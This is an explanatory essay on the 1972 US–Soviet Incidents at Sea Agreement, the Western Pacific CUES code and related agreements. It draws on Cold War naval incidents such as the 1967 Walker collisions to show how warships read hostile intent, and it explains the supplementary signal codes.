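# Incidents at sea agreements and shared signals for reading hostile intent

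## Why warships at close range misread each other

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) of 25 May 1972 set out how US and Soviet warships and military aircraft would behave towards each other on and over the high seas. Russia inherited the agreement. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a periodic meeting of the region's navies, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in April 2014 for much the same purpose. Neither text limits how many ships or weapons a country may have. Diplomats class them as confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that make military activity easier to read without changing the forces themselves.

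Rival navies often operate close together in peacetime. Each wants to know what the other's ships carry, how the crews drill and where the submarines are, and in the 1960s navies often found out by going to look. But a ship close enough to photograph a carrier is also close enough to shoot at it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in under two minutes, and a shell fired from a few hundred metres away arrives in about a second. A captain who waits for proof of an attack may lose his ship. If he fires too soon, he may start a war that neither government wanted. Such a war is the extreme case of what strategists call inadvertent escalation, a move towards war that neither side intended when it acted.

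### What a captain has to judge

Navies distinguish a hostile act, which is an attack, from hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. A captain has to infer intent from the other ship's conduct, such as its course and speed, where its guns point, and whether its crew answers signals. His superiors set standing rules in advance for what he may then do, so that he need not ask permission once a missile is in the air. Moss, a specialist in US–Soviet relations who wrote about INCSEA for the U.S. Naval Institute, points out that the American standing rules of engagement require a commander to act in self-defence against demonstrated hostile intent, rather than merely permitting it. He also asks at what point a fast pass at deck level by an attack aircraft demonstrates hostile intent. He offers no answer, and it is hard to see how there could be a general one.

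Each captain has standing rules for when to fire, and neither has read the other's. Navies keep these rules secret because anyone who knew exactly which approach would draw fire could safely do everything short of it. As a result, a captain cannot tell which of his own routine acts the other crew has orders to treat as the start of an attack.

Harassment makes misreading more likely because it works by resembling an attack. Aiming a weapon or flying an attack run without firing counts as a simulated attack, and it looks the same as a real one until the last moment. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), by the historian David Winkler, recounts how Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, shot flares, blinded people with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously while the carriers were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Admiral Sergei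 Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, complained that American jets buzzed Soviet ships and that American crews obstructed them and threatened them with weapons. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had faced down a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962 and later headed the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

Repeated bluffing also makes warnings less credible. The USS Banner, an American ship that intercepted radio and radar signals in the Western Pacific from 1965 to 1967, met Soviet or Chinese harassment on ten of its missions, according to RallyPoint's *SIGINT Collection Ships Part 4 of 8 Click Beetle Operations*. Other vessels closed in with guns trained on it, and their crews occasionally signalled "Heave to or I will open fire". The article lists a minor collision among the hostile actions, but no shots. In January 1968, however,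 North Korean forces seized another American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, so anyone who had concluded from the Banner's experience that trained guns meant a bluff would have been wrong that day.

### The Walker collisions, May 1967

The American public first took notice after two collisions in the Sea of Japan. Winkler's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (Naval Historical Foundation, 2016) gives the American side of the story. On 9 May 1967, a Soviet destroyer began to shadow the carrier USS Hornet, which was steaming with a screen of smaller warships. The next morning the destroyer USS Walker took over the job of "shouldering", or blocking another ship's path so that it has to turn away. In two hours one observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within fifty feet. At 11:06 the ships rubbed against each other for about a minute. The collision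 tore the Walker's radio antenna, dented a vent and mangled a paint locker, and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left dangling over the side.

On 11 May a different Soviet destroyer tried to pass the Walker and turned left in front of it. The American officer of the deck signalled "You are standing into danger" and "Do not cross ahead of me", then sounded six short blasts. The ships still collided, leaving a six-inch hole in the Walker and an eight-inch hole in the Soviet ship, both above the waterline. Nobody appears to have been hurt on either day.

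Accounts differ on why Soviet destroyers came so close to an American carrier group in 1967. Anatoly Sobolev, who said he commanded the Soviet ship in the first collision, published his account in 2005, and *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) retells it. By his account, he had orders to monitor the carrier group, and intelligence officers aboard his ship wanted photographs of the USS Davidson, a new type of escort, which meant coming within 200 or 300 metres of it. Some American officials at the time supposed that a captain with general orders to harass had misjudged the distance. Others supposed that Moscow wanted an incident to show its anger over Vietnam, or was retaliating for American buzzing of Soviet ships on their way to North Vietnam. Winkler suggests that the destroyer may have been drawing attention away from a possible submarine that an American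 helicopter had detected nearby an hour before the first collision.

All of these explanations fit the same track on a chart, and an attack would fit it too until the moment of firing. A technician from the Hornet remembered ready ammunition beside his own ship's gun mounts and Soviet torpedo tubes turned outward. His account is weak evidence because he wrote it decades later, in a reader's comment beneath Winkler's article. If he remembered correctly, both crews had made some preparations to fight while their officers were, by their own accounts, watching and blocking.

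Each side concluded that the other had collided on purpose. The Walker's captain thought the second collision was deliberate because within two minutes the Soviet crew flashed him a message accusing him of breaking the rules of the road, which he believed they must have written beforehand. The Americans also noticed that the Soviet crew had shut their hatches and secured their lifeboat. In the newspaper *Izvestia*, Gorshkov argued that the Americans had acted with "malicious intent", partly because the Walker had approached with its fenders already lowered. But a captain who had spent hours close to another warship would be careless not to put out fenders, and one who knew of the previous day's collision had good reason to shut his hatches, whether or not he planned to collide.

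Later investigation did little to reconcile the accounts. The commander of the US Seventh Fleet blamed the two Soviet ships and not the Walker's captain. Sobolev maintained that a Soviet film left no doubt that the Americans were guilty. The Americans also seem to have misidentified the first destroyer. The US Navy named it as the Besslednyi, but Streifer and Sabitov make a good case that it was Sobolev's ship, the Veskii, and that the two vessels had carried the same number, 022, at different times.

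The political reaction could have made the next encounter far more dangerous. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested giving American captains specific guidance on protecting their ships, up to the use of weapons. If Washington had agreed, the standing rules aboard its destroyers would have changed suddenly, and a Soviet captain would have had no way of knowing that a manoeuvre the Americans had met with only signals and a blocking destroyer in May could now draw gunfire.

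### The bomber near the Essex, May 1968

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16, which NATO called the Badger, crashed into the sea after making low passes near the American carrier USS Essex. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, it had flown from Severomorsk and passed the carrier twice, then made a third pass at very low height and went out of control as the pilot was leaving. All six crew died, and debris was found about 240 kilometres west of Norway. The archive places the accident in the North Sea, but The Aviationist's *That Time A Soviet Tu-16 Badger Crashed Into The Sea* (2016) places it in the Norwegian Sea.

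The Essex was conducting anti-submarine flights, and Commander Russ Dickens sat in his aircraft on the forward catapult, wondering why he had to wait to launch. Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026) reports that he then saw the top ten feet of a tail with a red star pass ahead of him. If that was all he could see, the rest of the bomber was below the level of the flight deck.

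This Tu-16 was a reconnaissance version with sensors for collecting electronic emissions, but it had a bomber's airframe. Its pilot might have been gathering intelligence, trying to disrupt the carrier's flying programme or practising an attack, and he could have flown much the same pass for any of these purposes. The crash created a further risk of misreading, because a Soviet aircraft had blown up beside an American carrier and Moscow had to decide whether the Americans had shot it down. The Aviationist attributes the loss to a stall, but if a nervous gun crew had fired a few seconds before the crash, it might have been very hard to tell whether the aircraft had stalled or been shot down.

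### What the collision rules left out

These encounters took place on the high seas, the waters beyond any state's territorial sea. The territorial sea is the belt of water along the coast where a state is sovereign, though foreign ships may pass through it peacefully. The law now allows a belt up to twelve nautical miles wide, but during the Cold War governments disagreed about the width, sometimes with fatal results. In November 1951 Soviet fighters shot down an American patrol aircraft near Vladivostok with ten men aboard. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents* reports that the Soviets claimed to have intercepted it seven or eight miles from shore. That distance was within the twelve miles Moscow claimed but beyond the three Washington recognised.

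On the high seas, only a warship's own state has authority over it, so captains depend on rules that every seafaring nation shares. The International Code of Signals gives ships a common vocabulary of flags, lights, sounds and radio messages. Separate regulations for preventing collisions determine which ship gives way. The current regulations, known as the COLREGs, date from October 1972, about five months after INCSEA, and came into force on 15 July 1977, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1977). Captains in 1967 worked under the 1960 edition.

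Under either edition, when two ships under power cross or one overtakes the other, one must keep clear and the other must hold its course and speed. This works well when both captains want to stay apart, but a shouldering destroyer gets in the way on purpose, and a shadowing ship means to be close. After the second Walker collision, each crew accused the other of breaking the same rules. The Americans cited Rule 21 and said the Soviet ship had failed to hold its course and speed. Only the ship with the right of way has that duty, so the Americans were partly conceding Gorshkov's point that the Walker had been overtaking and should have kept clear.

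A similar dispute reached the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, after the destroyer USS Rowan collided with the Soviet merchant ship Kapitan Vislobokov in the Sea of Japan in early 1968. According to the CIA, the Rowan kept its speed until a collision looked imminent, then turned away and reversed its engines too late. The American ambassador told Kosygin that the destroyer had the right of way. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Kosygin replied that the case was not convincing and that an apology was in order.

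Much of the provocative conduct broke no traffic rule. A ship can trail another for weeks at a legal distance. Collision regulations govern vessels on the water, so they did not apply to a bomber flying below deck level. They also do not regulate where a ship points its guns, whether it blinds another crew with a searchlight, or how it uses fire-control radar, which tracks a target closely enough to guide a weapon to it.

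Flight operations were a harder case because a carrier has to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land. A captain who wants to disrupt a launch can cut across ahead, so that the carrier must either break off or hit his ship. On 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer passed in front of the British carrier Ark Royal. The Naval Historical Foundation calls this a deliberate attempt to disrupt flying. The carrier struck the destroyer and knocked seven sailors overboard, two of whom died.

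The International Code served shipping in general but left gaps in naval business, and the INCSEA negotiators later provided for supplementary signals to cover them. In the air, even a signal that one crew thought clear could go unanswered. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1970) records a Soviet official's complaint on 17 November 1970 that an American reconnaissance aircraft nearing Soviet airspace over the Barents Sea had not responded to "appropriate signals" from fighters. A fighter crew cannot tell from the lack of a response whether the other crew is refusing to comply or does not understand the signal.

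### How the two agreements came about

Washington proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968. Winkler, citing a State Department memorandum, dates the proposal to 16 April, which is better supported than the March date given by the Federation of American Scientists. Moscow did not take up the offer until 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told an American diplomat that the "competent organs" were ready to talk.

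That was the day after the Ark Royal collision, but in 1996 Winkler rejected a connection because no government bureaucracy reacts so quickly, which seems right. He pointed instead to slower causes, including the exposure of the Soviet merchant fleet, the Soviet navy's wish for equal standing with the American one, and fear of an accidental fight. Winkler also reports that at a reception in Leningrad, a senior Soviet captain told an American delegate, Robert Congdon, that the fast-growing navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties, some of whom lacked the maturity and shiphandling skill. Congdon was recalling this some twenty years later, but if he remembered correctly, Soviet admirals worried about their own captains' judgement as well as the Americans'.

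The two delegations first met in Moscow in October 1971, probably in the week of the 12th. Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute places the talks in the same week as the announcement of President Nixon's Moscow summit, which the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (2006) dates to 12 October. The Federation of American Scientists' date of 1 October looks like a slip. The delegations reached a provisional understanding, but the Soviets wanted more, particularly on encounters between aircraft. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), the White House aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt relayed the American delegation's warning that final Soviet approval would depend on a further round. He also recommended a study to protect American "operational and intelligence interests". The Soviets also pressed for fixed minimum distances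 between ships. The US Navy wanted to make close encounters safer without giving them up, and the Americans refused, partly because distance would have hindered their own intelligence collection.

The second round of talks took place in Washington in May 1972. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith credits the speed of the work, two sessions of nine days each, to naval staffs who focused on practical matters and avoided political publicity. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the crash near the Essex, and it took effect immediately. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

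CUES took far longer to agree. Zhou (2014), in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, writes that New Zealand first proposed it in 1994, while other accounts give 1999 or 2000. The dates may belong to different drafts, since Zhou, a Chinese military scholar, calls the 2014 text a "new edition", but that is a guess. China rejected the code in 2012. In December 2013 the American cruiser USS Cowpens had to take evasive action in the South China Sea to avoid a warship supporting China's first aircraft carrier. Four months later, on 22 April 2014, China hosted the symposium at Qingdao and joined a unanimous vote for the code, in which Zhou counts 21 member states. Vice Admiral Xu Hongmeng of the Chinese navy told Reuters at the meeting that the code was voluntary and would not influence matters in the East and South China Seas. At the time, Chinese and Japanese ships were routinely shadowing each other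 around disputed islets.

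## The conduct that INCSEA and CUES rule out

INCSEA has ten short articles. Under Article I, the agreement covers warships, the auxiliaries that supply them or gather intelligence, and military aircraft. Article II requires both governments to make their captains follow the ordinary collision regulations. A U.S. Navy instruction, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), explains INCSEA to American commanders. According to the instruction, the agreement adds guidance on surveillance and military flying, which the collision regulations did not fully cover.

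### Ships near other ships

Article III begins with a general duty to stay well clear of the other side's ships, except when a ship must hold its course and speed because it has the right of way. Without the exception, a captain might have had to turn to obey the agreement and go straight on to obey the Rules of the Road. But a captain can exploit the exception by steering to a position where he has the right of way and then holding his course towards a carrier. The rule should keep a crew from mistaking a careless close pass for an attempt to ram, provided both crews agree on who had to give way. In 1967 the Walker's officers and Admiral Gorshkov could not agree on that even after the event.

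A ship can also obey the traffic rules and still alarm those nearby, so Article III forbids ships to hinder the movements of the other side's formations, which are groups of ships that manoeuvre together. A destroyer that cuts through the screen of escorts around a carrier may be there to take photographs or to fire a torpedo from inside the screen, and the escorts have very little time to find out which. In return, formations must not manoeuvre through crowded waters where a traffic separation scheme keeps opposing streams of shipping apart, though this clause has more to do with the safety of other shipping than with intent.

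Under the agreement, a ship watching another must keep "at a distance which avoids the risk of collision", as quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016). It also must not endanger or embarrass the other ship, which in seamanship means getting in its way. The clause treats surveillance as normal and regulates only how the watching ship manoeuvres. A captain followed by a foreign destroyer for a week therefore has less reason to wonder whether it is moving into position to attack, as long as it stays out of his way. The clause also makes the watching captain, who chose to be there, responsible for avoiding trouble.

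Paragraph 6 of Article III bars ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons at the other side's ships. The ban is meant to prevent the most dangerous misreading, in which a crew mistakes harassment for the start of an attack. The U.S. Navy applies it even to maintenance. An American ship may signal that it is testing its guns or missiles, but it must still keep them pointed away from Russian ships and aircraft.

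The same paragraph forbids crews from launching objects towards the other side's ships or shining searchlights on their bridges. At night, an approaching flare may look like a weapon for a few seconds. An officer dazzled by a searchlight may turn his ship the wrong way, and the other crew, unaware that he cannot see, would see only a warship turning towards them.

Two more clauses cover ships that cannot easily manoeuvre and exercises with submarines. Ships exercising with submerged submarines must show the warning signals in the International Code, so that a captain who sights a periscope nearby does not mistake it for an ambush. Ships must also keep clear of vessels that are launching or landing aircraft, or taking on fuel or stores from another ship under way. Two ships joined by hoses and cables cannot turn suddenly, and a carrier recovering aircraft that are short of fuel cannot easily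 stop. An approaching captain may have misjudged the distance, but to the crews involved he appears to be trying to wreck the operation. The Ark Royal collision of 1970 was such a case.

### Aircraft and advance warning

Article IV requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's aircraft and ships, especially ships operating aircraft. It forbids simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships, and dropping objects near them in a way that creates a hazard. A gun crew watching a bomber begin an attack run cannot tell whether the pilot intends to release anything. The bans give the crew reason to expect that a pilot on a routine flight will not begin such a run.

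INCSEA and CUES rule out less than they appear to. A pilot who flies fast, straight and low past a carrier without pointing a weapon at it is not clearly simulating an attack and is hardly performing aerobatics, so only the general duty of caution applies to him. The Soviet bomber that crashed near the Essex in 1968 may have been making such a pass. If so, INCSEA, had it been in force, would have left the two navies arguing about whether the pilot had been prudent.

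Article V requires ships in sight of one another to signal when they are about to launch or land aircraft. Before launching, a carrier usually turns into the wind to increase the airflow over the aircraft's wings. This may take it straight towards a foreign vessel watching it, whose crew then sees a large warship approach and begin launching attack aircraft. The article also calls for aircraft flying in darkness to show navigation lights when they can, which makes a patrol flight look less like a covert approach.

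Article VI requires each side to announce dangerous activities, such as missile firings, days in advance through the radio broadcasts that already carry warnings to mariners. The notice gives ships time to leave the area and makes a missile launch on the announced day much less likely to look like the start of a war. Raynova gives the notice period as no less than three to five days, which leaves the minimum unclear. A government could give three days' notice and say it had complied, while the other side could complain that it should have had five.

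None of these articles stops a navy from following, photographing or listening to the other side. The American instruction assumes that some missions will still take units near Russian forces, and requires units to carry out those missions with due regard for the agreement. The remaining articles deal mostly with reporting incidents and holding annual reviews, but Article X addresses a question the negotiators had failed to settle.

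### The dispute over fixed distances

According to Moss's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement became possible only when the Soviet delegation gave up its demand for minimum distances and accepted general rules of conduct, on the understanding that the two sides could discuss distances again later. Article X put that understanding into the agreement by setting up a committee to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances" between ships, between aircraft, and between ships and aircraft. The committee had to meet within six months of signature and send its recommendations to the first annual review.

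The review in May 1973 did not set a distance and instead produced a protocol about merchant ships. But Moscow did not drop the idea. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet who then chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement still did not specify how close the two sides could come to each other. In 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, named INCSEA among the agreements that the two countries could refresh. Moss took this as a hint that Moscow wanted to reopen the question.

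The great advantage of a fixed minimum distance is that radar can measure it. Suppose the two navies had agreed on 500 metres. Sobolev, the Soviet captain whose intelligence officers wanted photographs from 200 or 300 metres, would have broken the rule by going in for them, and the Americans could have proved it with a radar plot alone. Under the general wording, he could have replied that he was handling his ship skilfully and that there was no risk of collision. Fifty feet, the closest approach before the first Walker collision, would be indefensible under either rule. Most encounters are less extreme, and under a standard such as "well clear" the two sides can disagree about whether a ship complied.

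But a captain can exploit a fixed distance limit. If the limit is 500 metres, he can stay at 501 for a week with his crew at battle stations and use the radar plot to show that he is complying. He can also steer at a ship that is obeying the limit and then accuse it of being too close, because the distance alone doesn't show which captain closed the gap. A carrier could force a smaller ship to move simply by changing course, since the smaller ship would have to keep its distance, and nobody could enforce the limit in a narrow strait.

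The safe distance also depends on speed. At 500 knots an aircraft covers 500 metres in about two seconds, so a separation that is comfortable between two slow ships gives almost no margin when one party is a jet. Conversely, a distance long enough to reassure a ship's gunners about an aircraft would keep two ships so far apart that neither could see much of the other. This is presumably why Article X listed the three kinds of encounter separately. The angle of approach matters too, since a destroyer crossing a safe distance behind a carrier may be less of a threat than one twice as far away and heading for the carrier's bow.

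The US Navy's answer was to judge conduct by the collision regulations, which also use general terms and leave much to a captain's seamanship. Its 2008 instruction tells American pilots to keep "a safe distance" from Russian ships and aircraft but gives no figure. This approach can adapt to weather, speed and the state of the other ship, but two captains can disagree in good faith about what is safe, and a captain acting in bad faith can claim he thought his distance was safe. Moss points out that the American case has weakened because ships and aircraft no longer have to come close to see each other well, and radar, satellite positioning and video have made distances easier to measure and breaches easier to document. He suggests fixed distances for encounters that involve aircraft, where intent is hardest to read. He seems right, because a pilot has less excuse than a ship's captain for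 being within a few hundred metres of a foreign warship, and the warship's crew have far less time to think when an aircraft approaches.

Britain and Russia later took a more modest approach to setting a distance. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (2021) would change the British–Soviet incidents agreement of 1986 so that ships must make contact once they come within 20 cables (two nautical miles, or about 3.7 kilometres) of each other by day, or 30 cables (about 5.6 kilometres) at night or in poor visibility. The ships may come closer than that, but they have to talk. Two destroyers heading straight for each other at 30 knots would have about two minutes to do so after crossing the daytime line. A captain gains nothing by staying just outside the line, and if he crosses it in silence, he cannot use seamanship as an excuse. The two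 governments signed the protocol in Moscow on 27 May 2021, but it had not come into force when the British government published it that June.

### Filling the gaps in INCSEA

The 1972 text covered the two navies and their aircraft but left merchant ships and fishing boats unprotected. A protocol partly closed this gap a year later. It forbids military ships and aircraft to make simulated attacks on the other country's civilian ships, or to launch or drop objects near them in a hazardous way. The protocol was signed and took effect on 22 May 1973, according to the UNT Libraries catalogue record *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

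The protocol's duties fall mainly on the military side. Each government must tell its merchant captains about the agreement, but the captains do not have to use its special signals. The U.S. Navy notes a practical benefit of protecting all civilian ships alike. Its transport service charters commercial vessels, which keep their owners' markings and show no sign that they are working for the military. A Russian naval captain who meets one cannot tell whether its cargo is military or civilian, but the protocol bars him from aiming his guns at it in either case.

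An exchange of diplomatic notes amended INCSEA again in 1998. The original title referred to incidents "on and over the high seas", but the American instruction gives the amended agreement a title that refers to waters outside the territorial sea. The newer wording rules out an argument that INCSEA covers less of the sea than it once did. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a coastal state to claim economic rights for up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and a lawyer could have argued that this zone was no longer part of the high seas.

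The notes probably also added to the list of forbidden acts. The US Navy says in its instruction that the agreement bars the harmful use of lasers, deliberate interference with communications, and the dangerous firing of signal flares at ships or aircraft. Raynova, writing eight years later, says that the US-Russian agreement has no clause on lasers or signal rockets. She most likely worked from the 1972 text, while the Navy's list cites the text as amended in 1998.

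Submarines remain the largest gap. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that the agreement has no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out. In 2008 the US Navy still regarded submarines as covered only while they were on the surface. This is probably because a submarine that signals its position and intentions gives up its main protection, and a navy that trails foreign submarines would not want to confirm that it was there. Submarines therefore have no agreed rules of conduct towards each other under water, even though they are the vessels that find it hardest to detect each other and some carry nuclear missiles.

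INCSEA also doesn't cover the territorial sea or encounters between opposing soldiers on land. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for dangerous encounters in those places. One such encounter came in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped American ones in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. American and Soviet officers met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, using INCSEA as their model. Crowe and the Soviet chief of the general staff signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990.

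The text, printed as the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four activities:

- entering the other side's national territory by mistake or because of an emergency;
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both governments have agreed to treat as sensitive;
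- interfering with the other side's command and control networks, the communications through which it directs its forces, in a way that could cause harm.

The rules for accidental entry are meant to keep a border force from mistaking a lost aircraft for the first aircraft of an attack, one of the worst misreadings it could make. A crew that knows it has strayed, or is about to, must keep trying to contact the other side, which must give instructions and whatever help it can. The crew must then leave or go to a place the other side names, where it may contact its own diplomats and get help with repairs. The two governments had no such procedure at the time of the 1951 shooting near Vladivostok.

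The agreement sets out procedures for suspected laser use and jamming. A crew that believes a laser is endangering it must immediately try to contact the suspected source. If the other side is using a laser nearby, it must investigate and, if the beam could do harm, stop. Under the weaker clause on jamming, a crew that detects interference "may" report it but does not have to. The negotiators may have foreseen that some commanders would rather not reveal what they could detect. Both procedures allow for innocent causes, because a rangefinder or a badly tuned transmitter can cause accidental injury or interference.

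Either government may propose a Special Caution Area, but the other may refuse, and either may later end the arrangement after giving notice. Inside such an area, the two forces must keep communications open. The need for consent limits the value of these areas in a crisis, because a government that benefits from confusion in a region can refuse to designate one there. The agreement also preserves each side's right of self-defence. A commander may still fire in response to what he honestly believes is an attack, so the procedures help only if messages sent under them reach him before he decides.

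Other NATO members made their own incidents at sea agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network lists agreements with Britain (1986), West Germany (1988), France, Italy and Norway (1989), Spain and the Netherlands (1990) and Canada (1991), and gives no dates for those with Greece and Portugal. Turkey signed in 2004 and its agreement came into force in 2008. These agreements closely follow the American text. According to Raynova, every agreement after the West German one added clauses on lasers and signal rockets, so French ships had written protection in 1989 that British ships lacked. The 2021 protocol would give British ships the same protection and ban deliberate jamming. It would also remove the word "manned" from the definition of aircraft, so that the definition could cover drones.

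Each of these agreements binds only its two parties. American forces remain bound by INCSEA under NATO command, according to the US Navy, but INCSEA does not cover the allies sailing with them. A Russian captain who meets a NATO squadron may therefore owe slightly different duties to different ships, and no duties of this kind to a ship whose government never signed such an agreement.

### CUES as a voluntary code

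CUES avoids a patchwork of separate agreements by offering one text to every navy in the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, but the navies accepted weaker commitments to get that breadth. The symposium's members are navies, although Hill (2014), in *Conduct for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES)*, repeats a description of the code as signed by 21 Pacific nations, which makes it sound like a treaty. *The Western Pacific Naval Symposium and Regional Naval Cooperation* (2021) quotes the charter, revised in 2010, which admits the navy of a state that has territory in the Western Pacific, or that borders the Pacific and has significant strategic interests in the region. An admiral can accept a code of practice for his captains without committing his country's foreign ministry or coast guard.

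Most of the acts that CUES discourages are familiar from INCSEA: simulated attacks, firing objects towards other vessels, shining lights on bridges, and aerobatics near ships. One important addition is fire-control radar, which CUES lists among the things a crew should not aim at another ship. The 1972 INCSEA text bans aiming "other weapons" but does not mention the radar that guides them, so a captain could lock on to a ship and claim that he had not aimed anything. In 1967 a gun crew could see whether another ship's barrels were moving, but a modern missile launcher may not have to move, and the first sign of an attack may be a change in the radar signal hitting the ship.

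The wording of CUES is much softer than that of INCSEA. INCSEA uses "shall not", while CUES lists actions that a "prudent commander might generally avoid". A captain accused of violating INCSEA has to deny the act or dispute the facts. Under CUES, he can admit that he aimed his radar at another ship and argue that prudence allowed it on this occasion, because the code describes only what a careful officer might generally do.

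| | INCSEA, as amended | CUES |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted it | Two states: the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium |
| Legal force | Binding agreement between governments | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Simulated attacks | Ships and aircraft "shall not" make them | An act the "prudent commander might generally avoid" |
| Fire-control radar | Not named; the text refers to aiming weapons | Named |
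| Where it applies | Waters beyond the territorial sea, and the air above them | Geographical scope unclear |
| Civilian ships | Protected from military harassment since 1973 | Outside the code, which covers naval vessels and aircraft |
| After an incident | The two navies must exchange information and meet for review | No duty to exchange information |
| If the two sides disagree | Talks between the navies; no arbitrator | No arbitration |

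INCSEA is legally binding and CUES is not, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. No court hears complaints under INCSEA, and neither side can fine the other for shining a searchlight. INCSEA does give the two governments a duty to explain incidents. Each navy must tell the other about collisions and other incidents and meet with it every year, whereas a navy that adopts CUES can ignore a complaint without breaking any promise.

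gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* quotes an unnamed US Pacific Fleet official who thought the code would do little to reduce the risk of collision, because anyone who intends to cause trouble will do so anyway. Gary Li, an analyst at the consultancy IHS Maritime, expected the code to reduce tension. He thought its lack of legal force would help because China wanted to keep safety at sea separate from its territorial disputes. Both views can be right, since a code of signals and good manners helps captains who want to avoid a collision but was never likely to restrain a captain ordered to block another ship.

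The limited coverage of CUES is a more serious weakness. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, to which CUES does not apply. Two years before the navies adopted the code, Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, made the same objection to copying INCSEA for use with China. He wrote that most harassment of American ships came from Chinese law-enforcement agencies and civilian proxies such as fishing trawlers, which an agreement between navies would not cover. He also argued that Washington and Moscow had both wanted free access to the world's oceans, while American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea could not be reconciled. This second objection is less convincing as a case against safety rules, because two governments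 can disagree about whether a ship has the right to be somewhere and still agree not to point missiles at it.

The United States and China settled on something looser than INCSEA. In November 2014, seven months after the vote on CUES, the US Department of Defense and the Chinese Ministry of National Defence concluded a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on how their forces should behave when they met. Its first set of rules covered encounters between ships and drew on CUES and the COLREGs. A supplement in September 2015 added rules for encounters between military aircraft, including advice to aircrews against rude language and unfriendly gestures. The memorandum covers the two countries' armed forces, so it leaves out the coast guards and fishing fleets that had worried Pedrozo.

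## The signal codes and how a message is sent

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a table of supplementary signals for use between their units, to cover naval situations that the International Code of Signals did not. The U.S. Navy listed 53 of them in its 2008 instruction and told commanding officers to use them "to the maximum degree possible" near Russian ships and aircraft. The Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* replaced that instruction on 5 April 2021 and reissued the table.

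The table also appears as an appendix to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the American edition of the worldwide code. Navy staff updated the appendix in 2020, and its wording differs from the 2008 table in a few places.

### How a signal is put together

The table of supplementary signals takes up four pages. Each signal consists of two letters and a number and has one complete meaning, so an officer can look it up in his own language without composing or translating a sentence. The International Code works the same way, although older editions also let sailors assemble messages from separate words. Its first edition, published in 1857, contained 70,000 signals.

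Some signals need a second number to give a distance, course, time or direction. The U.S. Navy explains several of them:

- RT9-6 means that the sender will cross behind the other ship at a distance of 600 metres.
- UY1-120 means that the sender is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a true course of 120 degrees, which is 30 degrees south of east.
- RU2-5 means that the sender will begin a turn to port (left) in about five minutes.
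- UY3-2 means that the sender is preparing for gunnery exercises and asks the other side to keep clear of the danger to the east.

The second number has no unit, so its meaning depends on the signal before it. A 6 means 600 metres after RT9, six minutes after RU2 and west after UY3. The International Code can mark such numbers with a letter, such as R for a distance in nautical miles, but the Navy tells crews to leave these letters out because each supplementary signal is already precise. That is mostly true, but the table allows distances in hundreds of metres or hundreds of yards, so a 6 could also mean 600 yards, which is about 550 metres.

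UY1 covers both launching and recovering aircraft, which look very different to a crew worried about an air attack. The message also gives a course, which is more useful. If the carrier turns to an announced course of 120 degrees and stays there, it is doing what its captain said it would, even if the turn brings it towards the watching ship. UY3 gives a direction from the sender in steps of 45 degrees, but no range. Ten kilometres out, a sector that wide is about eight kilometres across, so a pilot learns roughly which area to avoid but not where the shells will land.

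The dash also matters, because without it a reader could mistake UY1-120 for UY11-20, and UY11 means "I am testing my missile systems." On a flag hoist the dash is a tackline, a two-metre length of bare rope between groups of flags, and on the radio the operator says "tack".

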